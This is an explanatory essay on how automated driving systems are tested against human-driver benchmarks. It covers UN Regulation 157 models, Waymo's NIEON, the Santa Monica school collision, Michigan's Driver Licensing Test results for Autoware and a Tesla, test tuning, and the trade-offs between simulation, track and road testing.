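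Because the delay never changes, the model responds too late to a sudden swerve. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. When its centre leaves the wandering zone, its side is 0.475 metres from the line. If the car drifts at 0.5 m/s, it reaches the line in 0.95 seconds, and the model brakes 0.2 seconds after it crosses. With the 12-metre gap and the 8 m/s closing speed, the model stops in time, so the drift counts as preventable. If the car swerves at 2 m/s, it reaches the line in about a quarter of a second, and the model brakes 0.9 seconds after it crosses. Because the brakes also take time to build up, that is too late, and the swerve counts as unpreventable.

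"Performance model 2" anticipates cut-ins by checking whether the other car is moving sideways fast enough to enter the lane before the taxi has passed. It then compares the gap with two distances, one long enough for comfortable braking at 4 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, and the other just long enough for hard braking at 6 m/s². In the same cut-in, these distances are 14 metres and 11.3 metres. The 12-metre gap is three-quarters of the way from the comfortable distance to the hard one, so the model brakes at three-quarters of the way from 4 to 6, which is 5.5 m/s². A separate check allows for the other car braking at up to 7 m/s², and makes the model slow gently at longer gaps.

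Even here, the result depends on details as small as how quickly the brakes take effect. If they worked instantly, the anticipating model would need 11.3 metres and would avoid the crash. Under the regulation, braking builds up at a limited rate, which raises the distance to about 13.2 metres. The model would then hit the car unless it had begun to react before the gap fell to 12 metres.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with human drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US collection of recorded driving, in which a driver braked for a sudden cut-in. They reconstructed each event and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. With no reaction from driver or model, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

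The fixed-delay model reacted in 34 of the 38 events and braked later than the human in 27 of those, typically by half a second. It crashed in three events that the real drivers had survived, and in all three the other car was moving sideways fast. The anticipating model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, typically by 0.7 seconds and in five cases by more than 2 seconds. It once braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

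If the driver model reacts too slowly, crashes that people avoid will count as unavoidable for an ADS. A model that reacts too early sets too strict a standard. It may slow down for a harmless wobble and so have dropped back by the time the other car swerves. The crash then counts as avoidable, even though a good driver who sensibly ignored the wobble could not have avoided it.

The sample is small and American, and two-thirds of the drivers were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were average or somewhat worse. This counts further against the fixed-delay model, since a competent and careful driver should react sooner than they did. The researchers conclude that both models need substantial improvement if regulators are going to rely on them.

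### Waymo's always attentive driver

Waymo built its own reference driver, a model called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict). Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how the company used it before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. They concede that no human drives like this, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent when it replaced the road user responding to someone else's mistake.

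NIEON reacts sooner when a surprise unfolds faster, which deals with the main fault that Olleja and colleagues found in the UN's fixed-delay model. Waymo fitted NIEON's reaction time to recordings of people who were watching the road when something surprising happened. NIEON can also steer. Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best. A human choosing in the moment would not have that advantage.

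The tests cover conflicts that someone else starts, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Waymo compiled more than 13,000 of them for the two cities, 48 per cent involving pedestrians or cyclists. It favoured scenarios in which a collision is neither easy nor impossible for NIEON to avoid, because these separate good drivers from poor ones. Waymo ran all of them in simulation, much of it built from sensor recordings made on a test track.

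To pass, the ADS had to have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON. An event counted as serious if the predicted chance of a serious injury was at least 5 per cent for crashes between vehicles, or at least 1.5 per cent for child pedestrians. Waymo applied the rule to vehicles as a whole, to pedestrians and cyclists as a whole, and to each of 35 smaller groups of similar conflicts, so that good results in one group could not offset bad ones in another. The ADS could still hit someone whom NIEON would have missed, provided that it made up for this in other conflicts in that group.

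Waymo reported that the ADS met the criteria but gave no collision counts, so outsiders cannot tell by how much. The company also checked the scenarios against 419 simulated collisions from its road testing, each showing what might have happened if the test driver had not taken over. The collection did not cover 106 of them, about a quarter, and Waymo added scenarios for these. Nearly half of the missing ones involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways.

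A sensible change to driving software can lower its score. In one group of simulated scenarios with pedestrians crossing, a new version of Waymo's software had more collisions than the old one. The old version braked lightly and passed close by, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Most people crossing a road would prefer the new version. Waymo kept it because it still met the criteria against NIEON, but a rule that only counted collisions would have favoured the old version.

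### Who decides how good the driver is

Waymo also decides how fast NIEON reacts. Kusano and colleagues compare moving the reaction-time line up or down to choosing a better or worse driver from the human population. Waymo set faster reactions for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, because the injuries tend to be worse. That choice is defensible, but Waymo made it for a test of its own vehicle.

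The new UN rules permit this. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring than on fixed pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The accompanying guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Each manufacturer must explain how it determines and applies the concept, taking account of differences between countries. It may use a reference driver, a behaviour-based method or a combination, none of which is presumed to be better than the others. If it uses data on human drivers, it must select and interpret them properly.

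The guidance is not final. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its drafters planned to submit it to the UN vehicle forum in November 2026 for adoption in March 2027. Assessments against the competent and careful driver are also on the agenda of a UN working group meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

There is a good case for leaving makers this freedom. Regulation 157 fixed its constants, and one of its models then crashed where ordinary drivers had not. Correcting a constant in an international regulation takes negotiation, whereas a maker can improve its model as soon as better data arrive. The UN models also cover only three situations on motorway-like roads, and they can only brake. A driverless taxi in a city needs a standard for cyclists, junctions and children, and there is no agreed formula for those.

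The objection is that makers end up setting their own standard. In the cut-in above, a company that assumed a reaction time of 1.1 seconds could excuse a crash that a company assuming 0.9 seconds would have to count as a failure. Both could truthfully report that their vehicles matched a competent and careful driver. An approval authority can reject a poor explanation, but it needs staff who understand the model well enough to judge how a tenth of a second in the assumed reaction time affects which crashes count as failures.

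Waymo's model is an always attentive driver who picks the best manoeuvre every time. That is a demanding comparison, so it doesn't look like an attempt to lower the bar, but the next maker's model may be less demanding. A regulator could guard against this, and still leave makers most of their freedom, by having each one run its reference driver on the same set of recorded near-crashes, as Olleja and colleagues did, and publish the results. A maker would find it hard to defend a model that crashed where ordinary people had not.

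### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 in the morning. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked round its front, and crossed quickly behind a large SUV into the taxi's path. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

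According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026), Waymo said that its system detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that Waymo believed the vehicle had performed exactly as planned.

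The difference between 14 mph and 6 mph matters a great deal to a child, but a very small difference in reaction time can produce it. Constant braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. The taxi's braking took off 17² − 6² = 253 mph². If the modelled human also approached at 17 mph, the human's braking took off 17² − 14² = 93 mph². Had both braked at 7.6 m/s², the taxi would have needed to start braking only about 0.3 seconds earlier. Waymo's comparison is therefore no more reliable than its estimate of how fast an attentive person reacts.

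The approach speed matters just as much. The square of 15 is 225, less than 253, so a taxi that approached at 15 mph and braked just as hard over the same distance would have stopped before it reached her. This calculation is rough, and the taxi was within the speed limit where it hit her. But a careful driver passing a school at drop-off time, with a line of cars hiding the far pavement, might well have kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet, or gone slower.

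A comparison that begins when the child comes into view leaves this out. NIEON models a driver who responds well to a surprise, but sensible driving also includes slowing down where a surprise is likely. Regulation 157 requires such anticipation in general terms, but neither of its models would slow down near a school.

The US road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January to find out whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). It also planned to examine how Waymo intends its vehicles to behave around schools, including their adherence to speed limits. The NTSB had not yet determined the cause when it published its account in March.

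On the known facts, the taxi fails a rule against all collisions. It was within the speed limit at impact, and it passes the comparison with Waymo's attentive driver. Whether it passes the test of a competent and careful driver depends on whether such a driver would have started taking care before the child appeared.

### A car that insists on its right of way

Under traffic law, the other drivers would probably be at fault for Autoware's crashes in the simulated roundabouts, where Autoware had priority. Autoware might also satisfy a rule that an automated driving system must not cause a collision, since each crash began with another driver's aggression.

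Under Regulation 157, an automated driving system (ADS) must not cause foreseeable and preventable collisions. It must also avoid any collision that it safely can without causing another. Even when it has priority, it must therefore brake if there is time to do so safely.

A taxi that yields to everyone would also fail, because other drivers would soon learn that it always gives way, and it might never get into a busy roundabout. A sensible driver takes the priority they are owed but watches any car that is edging forward, and yields if it keeps coming, while moderate braking is still enough. A tester could turn this into a pass rule with the braking formula. Under Regulation 157, a collision risk is imminent once avoiding it takes braking of 5 m/s² or more, so the test could require the taxi to start slowing before the braking it needs reaches that level. The taxi could then keep going when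 another driver was only creeping forward, but would have to slow for one who was clearly coming in.

### A car that stays safe by blocking traffic

A taxi that stops whenever it is unsure will rarely run into anything. Autoware's halt on a green light would pass a no-collision rule if the traffic behind managed to stop, and might pass even if it didn't. Waymo's collision count, for example, leaves out impacts that involve only the rear of its vehicle and any collision while the vehicle is stationary, although its count of serious injuries includes them. Kusano and colleagues reason that the ADS and NIEON would perform similarly in such crashes. They also exclude later collisions with vehicles outside the original conflict from the tests, because predicting them would mean guessing how other drivers behave.

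The UN rules address the problem with a provision on unreasonable disruption to traffic. "Unreasonable" is hard to define because all driving makes other people adjust. In April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK proposed guidance that would allow normal interactions such as joining from a slip road, slowing for a traffic light or waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, even though the drivers behind have to change speed.

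Regulation 157 limits how much a lane change may inconvenience other drivers. The system should aim not to make an approaching driver slow down. If the traffic makes that unavoidable, and no more specific traffic rule applies, the system must not force the driver to brake harder than 3 m/s² and must leave a gap of at least one second's travel. A test for Autoware's mistake could set a similar limit, for example that the vehicle must move off within three seconds once the light is green and the junction is clear.

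## A driving test for machines

Pass rules only matter once they are part of an exam that a vehicle can fail. In 2025, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such an exam, the Driver Licensing Test, which is the source of Autoware's cut-in results. Like a human driving test, it checks basic skills one at a time, in situations that the examiners choose in advance. A companion test, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the vehicle in continuous simulated traffic to estimate how often it crashes.

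### How the test works

Liu and colleagues started from Peng's Mcity list and chose 14 scenarios for an ADS that drives on city streets. They reported that the 14 represent 71.5 per cent of crashes in that kind of driving. In October 2026, they published new results under a new name, the Behavioral Competency Test, and put the share at 63.3 per cent of crashes reported in one Michigan county in 2021. Both figures count crashes by type, so a rear-end crash on ice counts as represented because the test includes following another car, even though the test has no ice. The share of real crashes that resemble a test case must therefore be lower.

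To turn the cut-in into test cases, the team first worked out what a tester can control. The tester can choose how far ahead the other car is and how much slower it is moving when it starts to change lanes, but cannot set the speed of the ADS. The other car then changes lanes at a constant speed, whatever the ADS does.

To see how people handle cut-ins, the team next extracted 11,701 of them from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic. For each combination of gap and speed, they calculated the gentlest braking that would avoid a crash and compared it with how hard human drivers braked in the recordings. The comparison produced five bands of risk. The last column gives the cut-in limits the team published in 2026.

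| Band | Braking needed, compared with human drivers | Deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Among the gentlest 20% | under 0.27 m/s² |
| Low | Harder than that, but outside the hardest 10% | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² |
| Medium | In the hardest 10%, but outside the hardest 1% | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² |
| High | In the hardest 1% | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² |
| Infeasible | Beyond what drivers did or dry tyres allow | over 7.06 m/s² |

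The test leaves out trivial cases, which reveal nothing, and infeasible ones, which no vehicle could pass. The 2025 version divides the remaining combinations into cells and takes one case from the centre of each, with more cases where the risk is high. The 14 scenarios contain 723 cases in total. As with the cut-ins, a vehicle fails a case if it has a collision in any of the three runs. A vehicle that fails any case fails that scenario and the whole test.

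The no-collision rule is fairer in the test than it would be on the road, where some crashes are unavoidable, because the test leaves out infeasible cases. It is still harsh in the hardest cases, because the bands assume that the vehicle brakes at once. If a car cuts in 7.3 metres ahead at a closing speed of 8 m/s, the vehicle behind must brake at 4.41 m/s² to avoid it. A driver who took 0.75 seconds to start braking would have only 1.3 metres left, and would hit the car unless they had anticipated the manoeuvre.

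### Autoware's results

The table combines the 2025 results with the share of runs that ended in a collision in 2026.

| Scenario | Cases, 2025 | Failed, 2025 | Result, 2025 | Runs with a collision, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 46 | 14 | Fail | 0% |
| Following another car | 40 | 0 | Pass | 0% |
| A car going the same way drifts out of its lane | 46 | 7 | Fail | 0% |
| An oncoming car drifts out of its lane | 51 | 51 | Fail | 71.2% |
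| Another car turns left across Autoware's path | 57 | 21 | Fail | 55.6% |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 53 | 0 | Pass | 2.6% |
| Another car turns right into Autoware's path | 72 | 39 | Fail | 2.8% |
| Autoware turns right | 37 | 11 | Fail | 32.4% |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 33 | 26 | Fail | 78.8% |
| A pedestrian crosses at a crossing | 50 | 0 | Pass | 0% |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 40 | 0 | Pass | 6.7% |
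| Another car joins Autoware's roundabout | 74 | 55 | Fail | 45.9% |
| A stopped car partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0 | Pass | 0% |
| A traffic light changes | 40 | 0 | Pass | 0% |

In 2025, Autoware passed 499 of the 723 cases, or 69 per cent, but only six of the 14 scenarios, so it failed the test.

Liu and colleagues examined two of the failures closely. One was the crash with the left-turning car. Autoware was driving straight through an intersection when the oncoming car turned at close range, so avoiding it required harder braking than human drivers normally need. Autoware reacted in time but braked too weakly.

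The other failure began with a much milder danger. A pedestrian started to cross the road outside any marked crossing when Autoware was 14.7 metres away. Autoware did not brake until it was very close, and its braking peaked at only 2.5 m/s². In the 2026 version of this scenario, Autoware drove at 5 m/s. Braking at 2.5 m/s² from that speed stops a car in 5 metres, so Autoware could have waited almost two seconds before braking and still stopped short of the pedestrian.

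These two crashes require different fixes. Harder braking would have prevented the collision with the turning car. To avoid hitting the pedestrian, the software needed to recognise earlier that they were about to step out from the roadside.

Autoware again passed six scenarios in October 2026, but not the same six. It now passed the scenarios in which a car cuts in or drifts over from the next lane, but failed at turning left across traffic and joining a roundabout, which it had passed before. The number of cases had also changed, so the results don't show that the software got better at some skills and worse at others.

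The new cut-ins, for example, rarely required hard braking. The gap was under 2 metres in 82 of the 108 runs, but only two runs needed braking above 2 m/s², because a car that cuts in close ahead at nearly the same speed is easy to avoid. Autoware's average braking stayed between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s² in every run, regardless of how much was needed. It might well have failed again on cut-ins with higher closing speeds.

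### What a pass is worth

Three runs per case are enough to catch a vehicle that usually crashes, but not one that crashes occasionally. If the chance of a collision on each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of getting through all three is (1 − *p*)³. A vehicle that crashes in 30 per cent of runs of a case therefore has a 0.7³, or about 0.34, chance of passing it.

| Chance of a collision on each run | Chance of surviving three runs | Runs needed to catch it 95% of the time |
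|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 5 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 299 |

A vehicle is much less likely to pass the whole test of 2,169 runs by luck. If it had a one in a thousand chance of colliding on each run, it would complete them all without a collision only about 11 per cent of the time. The test is therefore most likely to miss weaknesses that are confined to a few cases.

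Autoware had weaknesses of this kind. In one of the 2026 cases, a car turned right into its path with 1.25 seconds left before a collision, and Autoware hit the car without braking. When Liu and colleagues ran the same case twice more, Autoware had between 1.26 and 1.28 seconds. It braked and avoided the crash both times, so a tester who had seen only those two runs would have passed it.

This result also casts doubt on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. The vehicle passed one case but failed the same case when it had a few hundredths of a second less to spare.

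The assumption matters because Liu and colleagues use it to calculate the confidence level of a pass, which they set at 95 per cent in the 2026 trial. This is not the chance that the vehicle is safe. In simplified form, it is

confidence = 1 − Σ *w* × *p*

Here *p* is the chance of a hidden failure in one part of the range of gaps and speeds, given the tests passed nearby, and *w* is that part's weight. The weight is inversely proportional to the risk, so easy situations count for more.

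Suppose half the range is easy and half is hard, and the hard half is rated four times as risky. The easy half then gets 80 per cent of the weight. With a 2 per cent chance of failure in the easy half and 15 per cent in the hard half, the confidence is 1 − (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.15), or 0.954. The vehicle would be certified at 95 per cent even though it would crash in about one in seven of the hard situations.

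Avoiding a collision does not always mean that the vehicle drove well, either. In 2026 tests where pedestrians crossed the road away from a crossing, Autoware avoided them in 21 of 99 runs. In 15 of those, it got past before the pedestrian reached its path. In some of them, it started braking only when its front was more than 3 metres into the stretch where it could have hit the pedestrian.

Liu and colleagues also tried the test on a real Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. They mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that the Tesla could drive over safely. They ran five cases in which the dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path and five in which the dummy child crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The Tesla drove at 20 mph on the empty test road and passed all ten.

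The team presents the trial as a demonstration that the test works on a track, not as a full test of the Tesla. The ten cases covered every level of risk, and Autoware would probably have failed several of them. But a vehicle that fails one case in ten still has a 35 per cent chance of passing ten in a row, and the trial left out the other 12 scenarios.

### The argument from the human licence

Henry Liu, who leads the Michigan team, wants the US government to make a test like this compulsory. Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, reports the proposal. The argument has four steps:

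1. People must pass a test before they may drive alone.
2. The test keeps incompetent drivers off the road.
3. An incompetent ADS is at least as dangerous as an incompetent person, and a test would expose it too.
4. An ADS should therefore have to pass a test before it drives alone.

People must do more than pass a test to get a full driving licence. Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, point out that every US state puts young drivers through stages. They typically drive under supervision first, then on a restricted licence, and finally on a full one. Philip Koopman, the engineer who wrote the 2016 blog post on driver tests, notes that they must also be old enough.

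The test plausibly keeps out incompetent drivers. Liu accepts that no test could prevent every crash, but the aim is to stop vehicles that perform badly from reaching the public, and a test that did this even some of the time would be useful.

An incompetent ADS may well be more dangerous than an incompetent person. A learner who barely passes the test endangers the people around one car, but a company can install software that barely passes in thousands of vehicles, which will all have the same weakness.

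Sivak and Schoettle also favour a licensing test, partly because makers use different sensors, maps and software, so their vehicles will differ in ability just as people do. They also cite poor performance in rain and snow, and prototypes that sometimes crossed the centre line on bends in good weather. On the first coast-to-coast trip by a self-driving car, a human drove about 34 of the 3,400 miles, and Sivak and Schoettle wanted to know why. A standard test would provide this kind of information about every maker's vehicles.

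They also note that whoever writes the test faces an awkward choice between passing vehicles that obey the law and passing vehicles that break it in the ways other drivers expect. Human drivers routinely exceed the speed limit a little and roll through stop signs, and by 2015 some makers were programming their vehicles to drive more like people.

Liu's case for a national test is mostly about gaps in US regulation. In 2024, Liu called it reactive because makers certified their own vehicles and the government investigated only after serious incidents. Europe and China already used outside testers, and Beijing has its own driving exam for autonomous vehicles. In *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Hill, Liu and Greg McGuire, managing director of Mcity, say they have about 50 tests ready. They have put several commercial systems through the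 licensing test and found deficiencies that the makers had to correct.

Some companies fear that testing would delay them. Liu replies that a basic test should be "small cake" if their vehicles are ready for large-scale use. This is a good argument for a minimum standard. An easy test is a small burden for a competent company, and it still keeps out a system like Autoware, which in the companion test crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver.

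If every serious company finds the test easy, passing it does little to show which of their vehicles are safe enough. Liu and McGuire still expect it to reassure regulators and the public, once makers have passed and certified themselves. Their best evidence of safety is a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of claims over 25.3 million miles of driving. It found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury, a result Waymo achieved without a national driving test.

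### What an examiner takes for granted

In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)*, Koopman (2020) goes through the parts of a human driving licence and shows how much each one depends on assumptions about the applicant.

The written test covers the rules of the road, but not what to do when they conflict. If a lorry has broken down on a two-lane road, a person will usually wait for a gap and cross the double yellow line to get round it. A vehicle programmed only with the rule might wait for hours.

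The eyesight test checks whether a person can see clearly, but not whether they know what they are looking at or what it might do next. Sivak and Schoettle noticed that no US state tested pattern recognition, and thought this was because all humans are good at it. Their examples of things a computer might fail to recognize were a fallen power line and a flooded road. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2015, but an examiner who can assume this ability in a person still needs evidence of it from a machine.

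The road test covers parking and signalling, but rarely emergencies such as a burst tyre or failed brakes. Another driver ran a red light during Koopman's own test, but only by chance. Examiners assume that anyone old enough to take the test has the judgement to handle such events. Koopman doubts that machine-learning systems can detect when they are in a situation they can't handle, and knows of no good way to test whether a vehicle has the judgement of a 16-year-old.

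*From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* argues that people are presumed, "rightly or wrongly", to have the common sense to behave ethically in new situations, but that automated vehicles are not, and probably should not be.

Autoware's results with pedestrians show why the presumption is unsafe. In 2025, Autoware passed all 50 cases at a marked crossing but failed 26 of the 33 away from it. An examiner who saw a learner stop for people at the crossing 50 times would not worry that the learner might run over someone 20 metres further along. In the 2026 runs, Autoware took 0.6 to 1.5 seconds to start braking at the crossing, but 1.0 to 3.1 seconds elsewhere, in the runs where it braked.

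The Michigan test partly meets this objection because it relies on fewer assumptions than a human examiner makes. It tests the two kinds of pedestrian crossing separately, each at dozens of distances and speeds. But it provides no evidence about how a vehicle would handle a broken-down lorry or a flooded road, since neither is among the 14 scenarios.

The Autoware trial also left out the equivalent of the eyesight test. Liu and colleagues bypassed the software that interprets sensor data and told Autoware exactly where everything was. Its failures in simulation were therefore failures of judgement and control, and its passes are no evidence that it could have spotted the pedestrian through its own cameras. The Tesla did have to rely on its own sensors. The equivalent of the written test covered only one traffic rule, about traffic lights. The team says a real test would need more.

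Koopman thinks a vehicle that can't pass a driving test has a serious problem, and that a road test should be part of any approval. But Koopman objects to treating a pass as sufficient. Engineers design an airliner to be safe and use test flights to check that their process worked, rather than relying on the flights alone to certify it.

Liu and Koopman therefore agree that a vehicle that fails should not carry the public and that a pass is not enough, but they differ on what else to require. Liu's team adds a second test in unscripted traffic, while Koopman wants evidence of how the company designed and built the system. A regulator has good reason to ask for both. A test in unscripted traffic can reveal faults that the designers never thought of, and design records can cover failures, such as loss of brakes, that are too dangerous or too rare to wait for in a test.

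### Tuning to the test

Any company that knows the test cases in advance can practise them. Liu and colleagues put the source code for the 2025 test online. Other researchers can therefore check the work, but a manufacturer can also run all 723 cases in private, find the ones its vehicle fails, and adjust the software until it passes.

Some changes made to pass the test are improvements it is meant to encourage. The commercial systems that Mcity tested drove better after their makers corrected the faults it had found. If Autoware's developers let it brake harder because it had hit a left-turning car, it would also do better in many situations outside the test. Repairs that work only on the test are a problem. Developers could make the software brake early for a car that turns left at one particular speed and distance, without improving how it responds at any other speed. They might even do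 this by accident, by trying changes until the failures disappear.

Tuning of this kind would undermine the confidence calculation. A pass at one combination of gap and speed is evidence about similar combinations only if the developers have not tuned the vehicle to that one specifically. A vehicle tuned to the published cases could pass all of them and still fail at many of the values in between.

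The obvious remedy is to keep the exact cases secret or draw them at random. Human driving tests work similarly, since learners know which skills the examiner will check but not when a pedestrian will step out. A regulator could publish the scenarios and the ranges of gaps and speeds, then pick new values for each exam. Liu and colleagues randomise the surrounding traffic on every lap of their companion test, partly to stop makers from gaming it.

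An examiner can quickly detect crude tuning by using new cases. Autoware failed 14 of the cut-in cases in 2025, or 30 per cent. If its developers had patched only those 14, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of passing ten new cases drawn in the same way. A smaller weakness is harder to detect. A vehicle that fails 5 per cent of possible cut-ins has a 60 per cent chance of passing ten new cases, and the examiner would need 59 cases for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the weakness.

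If cases are drawn at random, one company might get an easier set than another, and a company that failed could reasonably complain. An examiner could reduce this unfairness by drawing the same number of cases from each band of risk for every company. The examiner could also settle disputes by publishing the cases afterwards, but each set could then be used for only one exam.

Retakes would also need a limit. A vehicle with a 34 per cent chance of passing by luck has a 72 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Human learners retake the test too, but they normally practise in between. A regulator could similarly require a maker to explain what went wrong and what it had changed before allowing another attempt.

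Secrecy doesn't help if a maker tunes its vehicle to the pass rule. If a vehicle can fail only by colliding, the safest way to pass is to drive extremely cautiously, and several of Autoware's passes in 2026 looked like that. When following another car at a steady speed, Autoware stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind, although driving manuals recommend about 3. When a stopped car partly blocked the lane, it usually stopped more than 5 metres short. Liu and colleagues now grade each run on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative, but the grade doesn't affect whether the vehicle passes. A regulator that wanted to discourage timid driving would have to include the grade in the pass rule.

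## Simulation, test track and public road as places to test

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware in a simulator and the Tesla on a track. A tester could also wait on a public road for another driver to cut in. Each step from simulator to track to public road brings the test closer to the conditions a driverless taxi will face, but gives the tester less control over what happens.

| Setting | Who controls the other road users | What it can show | What it misses |
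|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of a recorded drive | Nobody: they repeat what they did | What the software detects in real sensor data | How people would react to the new vehicle |
| Interactive simulation | A computer model | Thousands of variations, including deadly ones | Anything the models leave out or get wrong |
| Test track | The tester, using robots and dummies | How real brakes, tyres and sensors perform in a chosen case | Dense traffic and real human behaviour |
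| Public road | The road users themselves | How the vehicle copes with real traffic, light and weather | Most dangerous cases, which seldom turn up |

*Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023), from the French ministry's DGITM, compares the costs of testing in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. Simulation is cheap to run, but the software is not cheap to build, validate and maintain. Track tests need staff and special equipment. DGITM rates public road tests as expensive, but cheaper than track tests.

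That ranking can change for a particular test case. Staging the 69,984 cut-in combinations counted earlier would take 243 days on a track. A thousand copies of a simulator could run them all in 23 minutes, at 20 seconds a run. On the road, ordinary cut-ins take almost no extra effort to test because they happen anyway. But if a severe one happens every 1,000 miles, a test car averaging 20 mph needs 50 hours to meet one, and the other driver chooses the gap.

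### Recorded drivers and simulated ones

The simplest simulation replays a drive that a real car recorded. Engineers feed the recorded sensor data to new software and look at what it detects and how it would have responded. This works well until the new software would have driven differently from the original car.

Suppose the original driver held a steady 13.4 m/s with a van 15 metres behind, and the new software brakes at 3 m/s². The recorded van keeps its speed, because its driver had no reason to slow down, and hits the taxi after 3.2 seconds, though a real van driver would probably have braked.

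Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, call failures that occur only in simulation false alarms. A simulation that hides real failures is more dangerous because it creates false confidence. For example, if a recorded driver slowed to let the original car merge, that driver will also slow in the simulation for a taxi that hesitates and merges a second later. A real driver might have closed the gap by then.

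In an interactive, or closed-loop, simulation, the other road users respond to the taxi. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, compares this to a video game in which every action has a reaction. A simulated van can brake for the taxi, but its driver is only a model of a person. If the modelled drivers give way too readily, a taxi that barges into gaps will look safe. A model that reproduces recorded traffic accurately may still have this fault, because the taxi can create situations that nobody recorded.

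Simulators also differ in the input they give the automated driving system (ADS). Some give it the exact position of every object, as in the Autoware trial. Others generate camera images, radar signals and lidar returns (distances measured with laser pulses). They may calculate this data from the physics of the sensor, or use a neural network to redraw recorded scenes from a new viewpoint. A simulated image that looks right to a person can still lead the software to a different decision than a real one would. The safety-rating organisation Euro NCAP, whose procedure also includes physical checks, allows its virtual tests to assume perfect detection. Passing those virtual tests therefore does not show that the vehicle detects objects reliably.

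### Robots on the track and people on the road

On a track, the tester sets the gap and speed of a dummy car on a robotic platform and can repeat the run as often as needed. The test uses the taxi's real brakes and sensors, but the dummies are less realistic. DGITM gives mannequins standing in for pedestrians as an example of what track tests represent poorly. A platform that follows a fixed path also has the same flaw as a recording, because it doesn't react to the taxi. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that testers cannot replicate environmental conditions, such as weather, on a proving ground.

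Engineers can also combine a real vehicle with simulated traffic. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the vehicle drives in an empty space while its software receives simulated sensor data. In mixed-reality testing, the software receives real sensor data with virtual objects added. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a truck on a closed track surrounded by simulated road users that react to it. A virtual child can run out in front of the truck without anyone getting hurt. Full-size tests of this sort need a lot of space and money, so Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025) used scaled-down cars in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*.

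DGITM would reserve public roads for tests that other settings cannot reproduce, and only where the risk to staff and the public is acceptable. Testers cannot script traffic, so their plan lists broad situations, such as crossing an intersection, instead of exact gaps and speeds. They can choose streets and times where a situation is likely to occur. Road tests help testers judge whether a vehicle can handle heavy traffic and drive courteously around other people, and can reveal problems with low sun or rain.

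A human supervisor makes these tests safer, but when the supervisor takes over, the test ends and nobody knows whether the ADS would have avoided the crash. Waymo had to return to simulation to estimate what would have happened.

### When a simulation is credible

A simulation is credible for a task if someone has measured how much its results differ from reality and shown that the difference is small enough for that task. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a study of simulated rain, examines whether this difference can be measured and whether it affects the test's conclusions. A simulator might therefore be credible for cut-ins on dry roads but not on wet ones.

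To check a simulator, engineers run matched cases:

1. They choose cases from across the range in which they want to use the simulator, including some that the vehicle only just passes or fails.
2. They run each case several times on the track and in simulation, with the same software, gap and speeds.
3. They compare the vehicle's path and speed in the two settings, and then whether it passed or failed.
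4. They state the range of conditions in which the results match, and justify any use of the simulator outside it.

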